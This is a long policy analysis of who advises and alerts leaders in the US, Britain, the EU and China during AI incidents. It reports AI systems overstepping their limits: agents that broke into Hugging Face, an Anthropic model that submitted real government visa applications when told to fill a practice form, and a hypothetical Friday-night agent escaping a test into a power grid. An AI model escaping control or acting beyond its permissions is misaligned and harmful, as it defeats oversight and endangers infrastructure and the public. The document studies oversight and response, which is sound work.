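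The offices it relies on have changed a good deal, though. In 2018 Congress created CISA, and the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, who chaired the Cyber Response Group. In 2021 Congress created the post of National Cyber Director. The annex gives the chair to the coordinator "or an equivalent successor", which could mean the National Cyber Director or somebody on the NSC staff. Insiders presumably know which, but a developer or a power company trying to find the responsible official might not.

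### What each adviser can contribute

The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, is the natural person to explain to the President what a model can do and where experts disagree. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, requires defence and intelligence officials to send their methods for testing AI systems to him and the National Cyber Director for review. The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology can draw on outside experts, but it is better suited to writing a report over several months than to answering urgent questions.

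The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy across departments and has become one of the administration's main links to AI developers. In July 2026 the administration set up a group in which developers and providers of essential services share information about software flaws that AI has found, to coordinate their response and avoid duplicating work. Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the NSA to create it. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the group includes developers of open-source models, though Cairncross did not name them.

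News of the group appeared on July 15, two days after OpenAI's agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face and before the government knew whose agents they were. Sharing information about software flaws through the group could help a bank repair its systems, and the group's contacts would be useful in a crisis. But nothing in the announcement made the group the place for a company to report that it had lost control of a model.

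Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, brings together the work of the spy agencies. In an AI incident, the President would mainly want Clayton's view on who was responsible, especially whether a foreign government was involved. The June 5 memorandum also requires the director to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The intelligence agencies are likely to know less about a runaway American model, because the evidence is in a private company's logs and the law restricts their spying on Americans.

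Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the former Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested advanced models and know people at the companies that build them, but their route to the President is weak. The June 5 memorandum does not mention the centre or include the commerce secretary among its 15 addressees. It directs the defence and intelligence agencies to develop testing methods for national security AI. A President could therefore receive two technical assessments of the same model, one from Commerce and one from the NSA, with no rule about which to believe.

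CISA knows the pipelines, hospitals and power companies that an attack might hit, and it can give instructions to civilian federal agencies. In June a CISA official discussed a forthcoming directive telling those agencies to plan first for the most devastating attacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*). But CISA's links with industry have suffered. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, called for more resources for the agency and criticised the former homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, for cancelling a council through which the government dealt with infrastructure companies as a group.

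None of these officials has a clear duty to lead the response to an AI incident. The June 5 memorandum comes close to creating one by defining "AI incident response", but the published text never uses the term again. The definition is also limited to AI systems that perform worse than they should or lose data, whether through a malfunction or an attack. An agent that skillfully breaks into a power company does not obviously show "performance degradation". The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign the responsibility. If it does, the developers and infrastructure companies that would have to work with the official in charge at least need to know who it is.

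### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, a few days after AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It can therefore reach the President without going through the National Security Adviser.

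The choice of leaders makes more sense for policy than for emergencies. Ferguson's agency deals with consumer protection and competition. Kupor runs the government's personnel office, which is responsible for a planned reserve of outside AI specialists. Michael knows military technology but does not command forces. Only Clayton, as intelligence director, has an established role in a live cyber incident.

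The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends around February 12, 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it also asked the President's science council that day for a risk report, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last area should include loss of control, so the report could become the basis for a proper emergency plan, although it will not help with an incident that happens before it is finished.

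Two projects bear more directly on a live incident. Clayton and Cairncross are to run a working group on the voluntary accord, as Stan reported, and Michael is in charge of the planned early-warning system for developers. At the task force's November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting. The members also discussed how to get infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). If it lapses, company lawyers will have a new reason to advise waiting before contacting the federal government.

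The public evidence suggests that the task force makes policy and does not manage incidents. It does react to particular cases, as when it warned companies over Anthropic's visa applications, but that warning came afterwards. The November 12 meeting took place on the second day of that month's run of computer outages, but the administration's statement about the meeting, as reported, concerned reporting rules. This is weak evidence, because officials may have discussed the outages privately. But no public account describes the task force as having a place in the 2016 directive's structure, a duty officer or the power to give orders to an agency. A President could still ask its leaders for advice during a crisis.

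#### The missing cybersecurity agency

CISA is not among the task force's leaders. Geller (2026) pointed this out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after Trump's announcement, and noted that the group's job included coordinating with infrastructure companies. A month later, CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without the agency the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

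The criticism is persuasive. Clayton can say whether a foreign state is behind an attack and Michael can collect reports from developers, but neither runs an agency that routinely helps victims, such as water companies, restore service. A defender of the arrangement could answer that four leaders cannot represent every agency, that Cairncross covers cybersecurity and that CISA can join at working level. That arrangement would be good enough for writing policy, but during an incident it would give the people who work most closely with victims little direct access to the President.

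Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers, who work on infrastructure security at Auburn University, raised a broader objection before the task force existed. In *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026), they argued that a new title or organisation will achieve little without clear objectives, authority and accountability. They wanted designated authorities that could require limits on AI development, or suspend it, when safeguards did not keep up with the risks. As far as outsiders can tell, the task force has direct access to the President but no such authority of its own.

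### What powers could the lawyers offer?

Once the advisers agree on what should happen, the White House counsel, the NSC's lawyer and the Justice Department would list the lawful ways to do it. Declaring a national emergency gives the President only the specific powers that Congress has written into other laws, and most of these were written without AI in mind.

| Power | What it could do in an AI incident | Main limits |
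|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Stop foreign nationals from using a model, as in June 2026 | Do not directly cover American users or stop a system that has already escaped |
| Defense Production Act | Direct companies to put national defence work first | A poor fit for shutting down a model; counsel must confirm that Congress has renewed it since September 2026 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freeze foreign assets and block dealings with foreign companies | The threat must come substantially from abroad |
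| Communications Act, section 706 | Close or take control of communications facilities | For wired networks, requires a war or the threat of one; no president has used it on the internet |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Let the energy secretary order emergency measures on the grid | Orders must protect or restore the grid, and expire after 15 days unless renewed |
| Stafford Act | Send money, equipment and staff to affected states | Gives no general power to command private companies |
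| Emergency cybersecurity directives | Make federal agencies disconnect or repair their own systems | Cover government systems, including those that contractors run |
| Military cyber operations | Disrupt an attacker's computers abroad | Depend on good attribution and could start a wider conflict |

Emergency directives may be the quickest of these. Under the White House memorandum on government systems, the NSA's director can order an agency to take any lawful action to protect a national security system on reasonable suspicion of a serious threat. Such an order could cut a compromised model off from military and intelligence networks within hours, but it would not protect a hospital's systems.

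In August 2026, the administration added another option by announcing a programme for vetted companies to act against transnational criminal groups. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice will oversee it, according to *The feds want private companies to take the fight to cybercriminals* (Robles, 2026). Large technology companies have the skill to disrupt an attack quickly. But Bailey argues in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives are unlikely to accept operations with ill-defined legal and operational risks. The programme also targets foreign criminals, so it would be of little use against an escaped American model.

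Domestic action is harder to justify legally, because none of the powers in the table plainly allows the President to order an American company to stop running a model on American computers for American customers. The President could claim an inherent constitutional power to act. President Truman tried that in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. A court might be more willing to accept the claim if an AI system were spreading rapidly, and most companies would probably cooperate before a judge had to decide. Counsel should still tell the President which parts of a plan depend on that cooperation.

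### A hypothetical Friday night

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American developer on a Friday evening. By 10 p.m. it is inside the network of a Midwestern electricity company, which has detected an intruder but doesn't know what it is. Pentagon analysts use another copy of the same model in their work.

Once the electricity company calls the FBI, the 2016 directive works well. The FBI alerts other agencies and begins to investigate. CISA helps the company defend its network, the intelligence agencies look for signs of a foreign attacker, and the Energy Department considers how a blackout would affect the region.

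At midnight the developer notices its agent is missing. It could call the FBI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, someone it knows from the July coordination group or a member of the Super Intelligence Force. Michael's reporting system is meant to solve this problem but is still being developed. The directive tells an agency that learns of a cyber incident to notify the others, so information from the two calls should eventually reach the same agencies. However, no published rule makes a particular official responsible for recognising that both calls describe the same event.

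Around 1 a.m. the Cyber Response Group meets, under either the National Cyber Director or an NSC official. The FBI and CISA ask for a Unified Coordination Group and bring in the developer's engineers. The FBI leads the investigation and CISA leads assistance to victims. Stopping the model doesn't clearly belong to either agency, because it involves the developer's servers, several cloud companies and perhaps machines that the AI agent has taken over. Under the directive, reducing the immediate threat is part of the FBI's job, which is a reasonable basis for putting the FBI in charge. But the FBI would rely heavily on engineers from the company under investigation.

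The Principals join a call at 2 a.m. The Homeland Security Adviser should chair if this is a threat to the power supply, and the National Security Adviser should if it is a Chinese attack. Nobody yet knows which it is. The two advisers can agree on who chairs in a minute if they get along, but the chair also decides whether Kratsios, Cairncross, the commerce secretary and the head of CISA are on the call. Without them, the Principals could spend half an hour discussing retaliation against Beijing before anyone mentions the developer's missing agent.

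They then discuss shutting down every copy of the model. The developer is willing, but the Pentagon also has a copy. The June 5 memorandum directs national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on unless the government knows and approves. That protection is sensible in wartime, but here it means that the defence secretary, or an official acting for the secretary, must approve part of the shutdown. The published memorandum sets out no emergency procedure for giving that approval.

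By 3 a.m. the NSC staff are preparing a page for the President with two options and a note that the energy secretary disagrees with the recommendation. Meanwhile, Wiles has heard the news and put Clayton through to the President. The call is proper because Clayton is the intelligence director, and he is an obvious person to ask about an AI emergency because he heads the AI task force. But unless somebody has given Clayton the same page, the President may decide before learning that the energy secretary objects.

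## Who advises leaders in Britain, the European Union and China?

British officials have written guidance on who works out which department is in charge, a question that could delay the White House. The European Union has 27 national leaders and no single head of government, so advice about one incident would go to many offices at once. In China, the Communist Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, outranks the premier who formally runs the government, and very little is public about how advisers would brief either man.

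### Britain

COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, is the British government's central crisis meeting. It is a cabinet committee, so its ministers can take decisions for the whole government. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis manual, sets out three levels of response. Local services handle most emergencies. If they need national help, a lead department coordinates it. COBR takes on the most serious crises, such as those that spread across several sectors or differ greatly from anything the government has planned for.

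The response to an AI incident in Britain would probably skip the local level, because a fire brigade can do nothing about a model running on servers in Virginia. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires utilities and transport companies to cooperate in emergencies, but it does not list AI developers.

Either the lead department or the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, can conclude that an incident needs COBR. The Cabinet Office then advises Downing Street on whether to hold a meeting. The Food Standards Agency's *Incident Management Plan* instead has the Cabinet Office decide after consulting Downing Street and the lead department. The difference hardly matters, because no official would refuse a Prime Minister who wanted a meeting. The Prime Minister can chair the meeting but often leaves that to the lead department's secretary of state, and officials can also meet without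 ministers. A Cabinet Office unit keeps watch around the clock, much as the Situation Room does in Washington.

In British law an emergency includes an event that may cause serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, so the Cabinet Office could call COBR about an escaped model before it had caused any harm. The security part of the definition covers only war and terrorism, so lawyers would probably treat an accidental escape as a threat to human welfare, for example because it might cut off electricity or communications.

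Calling COBR too readily can hinder the response to an emergency. The Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)* records complaints from former police chiefs about how often it meets. One of them, Andy Hayman, warned that operational staff could end up "running around servicing meetings" and achieving nothing. This would be a bigger problem in an AI emergency, when the government might depend on a few dozen engineers who understand the model.

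#### Which department would lead?

The lead department is usually the one that makes policy on the subject. The Treasury, for instance, leads if critical financial services fail. The lead department gathers the facts, arranges scientific advice and briefs ministers, so the choice of department affects what the Prime Minister hears.

For AI, the obvious lead department used to be the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, split it up. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The published list of lead departments, in *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification Emergency Preparedness Response and Recovery*, dates from before the split, and the government does not appear to have announced which department now leads in an AI incident.

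Under the usual rule, the Cabinet Office would lead the response to an AI incident. That would give AI specialists a short route to the Prime Minister, but the Cabinet Office also runs COBR and settles disputes over who leads, so it would be ruling on its own role. It is also responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, so some officials advising on whether to switch a model off might have spent the previous year persuading departments to use it.

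An incident's effects could also put another department in the lead, such as health if hospitals lost the use of their computers. Under the Amber Book, if it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office advises Downing Street on the choice and coordinates the response itself until that is settled. British officials would at least know whom to call, unlike their counterparts in the imagined Friday night incident in Washington.

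Burnham's reorganisation also moved cybersecurity policy to a different department from AI. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked in SC Media UK whether the two could stay coordinated, since the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre depend on working closely together. Responding to an AI-driven attack would require both within the hour. However, the two bodies were already in different parts of government before the change, and their staff can still contact each other.

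#### Scientists, cyber specialists and model testers

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a group of experts that the government assembles to support COBR in a particular crisis. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser normally chairs it and explains its conclusions to ministers. SAGE has advised on swine flu, volcanic ash, Ebola and Covid-19. During the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, it estimated that even in the worst case, radiation was unlikely to endanger people in Tokyo. There is no public record of the government activating SAGE for an AI incident.

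A Prime Minister would want a worst-case estimate for an escaped model, but it would be much harder to produce than the one for Fukushima. Nobody can predict what a new model will do next as reliably as the Fukushima scientists could predict how radioactive material would spread.

The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is better prepared to act quickly. It sorts cyber incidents into six categories. The highest is a national cyber emergency, when ministers lead through COBR and the centre coordinates the work below them. Its specialists can advise on who is behind an attack and how to protect a network, but they are less likely to know why a model is behaving as it is.

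In Britain, advising leaders during an AI incident is the AI Security Institute's job. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who attends cabinet, said in an October speech that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The institute cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

Ministers probably could not order an AI model shut down quickly. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary emergency regulations, which could in principle cover a shutdown, but no government has ever used that part of the act. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament at the end of November, would bring data centres under cyber rules. As introduced in 2025, it would also let ministers direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. Ministers might be able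 to use that power to make a British data centre disconnect a model, but it would be of little use if the servers were abroad.

#### The Prime Minister's AI advisers

The post of personal AI adviser to Britain's Prime Minister is vacant, as far as is publicly known. Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, took the job in 2025. She reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She stepped back at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office promised a successor "in due course" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Downing Street was still looking in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which cited The Guardian.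 The new adviser's duties were to include the most advanced models, as well as AI in public services and AI's effect on graduate jobs.

The Prime Minister has plenty of other people to call. Leung remains vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a unit at the centre of government that Burnham created in July. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott, a senior official, runs it from day to day. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported the appointment in August.

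Vallance is probably the best placed of them in an emergency, because he explained uncertain science to ministers in COBR as Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023. But the taskforce's published remit is economic growth and better public services, and it does not mention crises. During an incident, a Prime Minister could reasonably ask for Vallance, Narayan, the institute's directors or the head of the National Cyber Security Centre. The government has not published an order in which to call them.

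#### The attack on the pensions department

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions gave a partial view of these arrangements at work. The attack hit on Thursday, November 26, and the department took its online services down as a precaution. ABC News reported in *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) that the department had confirmed by Saturday that the attack was deliberate. Pension and welfare payments continued.

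Burnham spoke the same day to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On Sunday the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to him about the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believe existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published on Monday, making it one of the clearest public records from 2026 of technical experts briefing a head of government about AI.

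However, the calls and the letter seem to have been mostly about the direction of AI research, especially systems that could improve themselves without human involvement. The published accounts do not connect them to the question of who had attacked the pensions department. The calls and the letter are good evidence that the institute and the developers can reach the Prime Minister over a weekend, but weak evidence of how they would advise him during an attack.

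Burnham's words on Monday showed why that advice matters. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham first told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" AI. Nobody explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since criminals automated their attacks long before they had language models. An adviser should have kept the Prime Minister to his first wording until the investigators had finished.

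His orders were more careful, because each made sense whoever was responsible. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review at the pensions department and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The announcement also set up a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, but did not mention a COBR meeting about the attack. The new committee could decide in advance who leads and who briefs. It would be a poor substitute for COBR during an incident, because COBR already has the staff and rooms and is used to meeting at short notice.

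### The European Union

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so in a serious AI incident the French president or the German chancellor would turn first to national advisers. Only national leaders could order a military response or use their countries' emergency laws. In France, technical advice has a fairly short route to the president, because the secretariat of the president's defence and security council oversees the national cybersecurity agency and helps to steer an institute for evaluating AI, founded in 2025. Germany's chancellor has chaired a National Security Council since 2025.

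#### Crisis response in the Council

EU governments coordinate through the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. Its Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) arrangements are meant for crises that affect several countries or sectors. The member state holding the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate them fully. Ireland holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, so an Irish official might have to judge how serious an AI incident in Germany was.

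The arrangements have three settings:

- In monitoring mode, governments and EU bodies share the reports they already have.
- In information-sharing mode, the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service also write joint analyses of the crisis.
- In full activation, the presidency holds round-table meetings with the affected countries, EU institutions and outside experts, and prepares proposals for ministers or national leaders.

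Full activation is automatic if a country invokes the EU's solidarity clause, a treaty promise of mutual help after a terrorist attack or a disaster. An AI incident that wrecked a power grid could qualify as a man-made disaster.

The Council has used these arrangements for migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, but there is no public record of an activation over AI. Their speed has depended on how quickly governments agreed that there was a crisis. The presidency began information-sharing on Covid-19 on January 28, 2020, and activated the arrangements fully on March 2, almost five weeks later. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, full activation took three days. An escaped AI that had done little visible damage would be more like Covid-19 in January 2020 than an invasion, so governments might be slow to agree that it was a crisis.

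#### The 2025 cyber blueprint

In June 2025 the Council of the European Union adopted a new blueprint for managing cyber crises, a recommendation that does not bind governments. National cyber response teams exchange technical details. Senior officials from the national cyber authorities, in a network called EU-CyCLONe, use those details to assess how serious the crisis is and what to do. Ministers then take the political decisions, if necessary through the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) arrangements.

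The middle group is valuable because its job is to turn technical findings, such as a list of compromised servers, into what a prime minister needs to know, such as whether the trains will run tomorrow. The blueprint should work for an AI-driven attack on several countries, because cyber agencies would see the effects as they would in any other cyberattack. It would help less if a developer lost control of a model that had not yet broken into anything, because national response teams would have no attack to report.

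The EU rehearsed the blueprint on June 10 and 11, 2026. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) describes an exercise with more than 5,000 participants and a scenario of coordinated attacks on ports and railways. For the first time in this series of exercises, participants practised calling in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident-response companies. AI had no reported part in the scenario, so the use of these cyberattack procedures against a runaway model remains an assumption.

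#### The AI Office and its scientific panel

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can draw on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the act, the panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the act's test for "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties for the developer. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the company.

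The office tells a board of national representatives about the alert. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the company to reduce the risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses. Under the act's timetable, these enforcement powers began to apply on August 2, 2026.

The panel can raise an alarm on its own initiative, while SAGE waits for the government to call it. This is a clear advantage with AI, because specialists may see a danger weeks before a minister hears of it. But the panel sends its alert to the AI Office, and no rule requires anyone to pass it on to a president or prime minister, or requires the Commission to act on it. There is no publicly known case of the panel issuing an alert.

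The act's rules for general-purpose models also do not cover models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. This leaves a gap where a leader might most want help. If the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in had attacked a bank in Frankfurt instead, the Commission might have had no clear power over the model, although the German police could still have treated the attack as a crime.

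National regulators have already used older privacy laws to take chatbots offline. Italy's data protection authority ordered ChatGPT to stop handling Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. The authority issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. The authority is independent, so the prime minister did not have to approve either order. In an AI emergency, a regulator might act before the country's leader does, or it might see no legal reason to act.

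### China

China's premier, Li Qiang, heads the State Council, the country's cabinet. In a grave emergency, Xi Jinping and the small group of party leaders around him would make the final decisions. Xi and Li have separate staffs, and a briefing for Li might not reach Xi in the same form.

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued China's current national emergency response plan in February 2025. It lists AI security incidents among the emergencies officials must prepare for. The plan sorts emergencies into four grades and leaves the less serious ones to local governments. By law, the State Council, led by the premier, decides on the response to the most serious emergencies and can set up a national headquarters to run it.

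China's plan is a framework, and more specialised plans are meant to supply the details. One for cyber incidents has existed since 2017. It makes the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, responsible for coordination and provides for a national headquarters in the worst cases. No equivalent plan for AI is public. An AI incident that looked like a cyberattack would presumably follow the 2017 plan, but it is unclear who would take charge if a model escaped from a laboratory without attacking anything.

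#### Who would brief Xi?

China's Cyberspace Administration has the shortest formal route to Xi, because it doubles as the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which he chairs. CNCERT, a national technical team, would supply details of the attack. The ministries of public security and state security would investigate who was behind it, and the industry ministry would deal with telecom companies. Xi's papers and meetings go through the General Office of the Central Committee, so its director could strongly influence what he saw first. No official document specifies who would speak to him in an AI emergency, so this account is an inference from the bodies' published duties.

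Independent technical advice is even harder to trace. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the AI security institutes, is a network of universities, laboratories and state research bodies with no published role in a crisis. The party's top leaders do hear from academics. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, where Xi called for systems of early warning and emergency response. A lecture planned well in advance can give leaders useful background, but that is very different from telling them during an incident that nobody knows what a model is doing.

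Chinese officials could probably take a public AI service offline faster than their counterparts elsewhere. Rules from 2023 let regulators order the suspension of a generative AI service that breaks the law. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration said that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products. These routine cases of unlawful apps and content show that regulators can give such orders, but not how they would handle a dangerous model that resisted. Many of China's best models are also free to download, and Chinese regulators cannot recall copies from computers abroad.

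China's greater weakness may be in getting bad news to its leaders. Local officials concealed the spread of SARS in 2003, and an engineer at a favoured AI company could have similar reasons to stay quiet. Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how far Beijing has fixed this problem and makes it harder for a foreign government to know whom to call.

### How the arrangements compare

Most of the crisis arrangements in this table have never been used for an AI emergency, at least publicly. Officials have acted on AI mainly under trade, privacy and internet law. The table includes the United States for comparison.

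| | Who convenes | Who gives technical advice | Who can order a model withdrawn | Used for AI so far | Only on paper for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Security Adviser | Science adviser, National Cyber Director, intelligence agencies, Commerce's testing centre | Nobody has a clear general power; Commerce can block foreign users | Export controls, June 2026 | The 2016 cyber directive, as a way to stop a runaway model |
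| Britain | Cabinet Office, with Downing Street | AI Security Institute, National Cyber Security Centre, chief scientific adviser; SAGE if activated | No minister has an explicit power; emergency regulations are untried | The institute's direct briefing of the Prime Minister, November 2026 | COBR and SAGE |
| European Union | National leaders at home; the Council presidency for joint crises | National agencies, EU-CyCLONe, AI Office, scientific panel | The Commission, for models on the EU market; national regulators on narrower grounds | Italian privacy orders, 2023 and 2025 | Crisis response in the Council, cyber blueprint, panel alerts |
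| China | Party leadership; the State Council under the premier | Cyberspace Administration, CNCERT, security ministries; their exact roles are not public | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators, for services offered to the public | Removal of unlawful AI products, 2025 | AI's place in the national emergency plan |

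## When and how should word of an incident reach the leader?

None of this crisis machinery starts until somebody tells the government that something is wrong. In an AI incident, the first person to know may be an engineer at a private company who has never spoken to an official. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

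### From an engineer to the leader's desk

Suppose an American developer's agent has left its test environment. The news would normally pass through six stages on its way to the President, and each can add a delay:

1. Monitoring software alerts an engineer, who may mistake the agent's behaviour for an ordinary fault.
2. The engineer tells the company's security team. The meaning of the alert can get lost here, as it did at OpenAI between May and July.
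3. The security team tells executives and lawyers. They will want to know what happened before admitting anything, and the lawyers may first check whether any law requires a report.
4. The company calls the government. It has to choose an agency, and several would be reasonable choices.
5. The agency tells the White House Situation Room. It may wait until its own staff have confirmed the story.
6. The National Security Adviser tells the President, perhaps after waiting for departments to agree on a recommendation.

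Most of these delays are sensible on their own, but if each stage takes a day, the President doesn't hear about the incident for almost a week. In the Hugging Face case, the first three stages took up nearly all the time, because OpenAI, by its own account, took about a week to connect its agents to the breach.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reported that other companies often disclosed similar breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Even a small incident can last for months. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*,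 it filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

Anyone can run a freely available AI model on their own hardware, where its developer cannot see what it is doing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which such models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it moved between devices. The first warning of an incident like this would have to come from a victim or a security firm.

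### What the law requires

No single federal law requires American developers to disclose dangerous incidents (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). State and European rules partly fill the gap. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

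| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that such an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
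| Both state laws, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

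The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter as much as the deadline's length. A company in California could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* starts its 72-hour deadline once the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation is a weaker excuse for reporting late.

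The 24-hour rule is less useful than it looks because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and most of the categories require that someone has been harmed. If an AI agent had entered a hospital's network and was about to disable equipment there, the event might not qualify until a patient was hurt, unless the agent had also deceived its developer. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but the law might not require it to.

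California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, so the 15-day reporting period never began. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, though the AI Act may not cover a research model the company never meant to sell. GovAI objects that the European system requires no independent investigation after a report arrives.

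The European deadlines in the table are for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) separates their duty from the one on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The deadlines come from a voluntary code by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the two-day limit applies even if the company has only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the disruption.

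*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that the first report can also have gaps, as long as the company records what is missing. Updates follow every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Accepting incomplete first reports is the right approach for a crisis, because a leader can do more with a few uncertain facts early on than with a finished report months later.

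None of these rules requires anyone to report an incident to a head of government. California's emergency office may forward a report to the governor or the federal government, but must first weigh trade secrets and security. New York's office may also forward reports at its discretion. California could therefore receive a report on the fifteenth day and never pass it on to Washington. That is tolerable for rules meant to help regulators learn from failures, but a president cannot rely on them for warning.

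### What a delay can cost

A simple calculation shows why days are the wrong unit for the worst cases. If an AI agent is breaking into poorly defended computers and the number it controls doubles every six hours, that number grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/6) after *t* hours. The six-hour doubling time is an assumption, not an estimate from any real incident.

If an intrusion doubles in size every six hours, a 24-hour delay lets it grow to 16 times its original size, and a 72-hour delay to 4,096 times. An agent that began with five computers would have 80 after one day and 20,480 after three.

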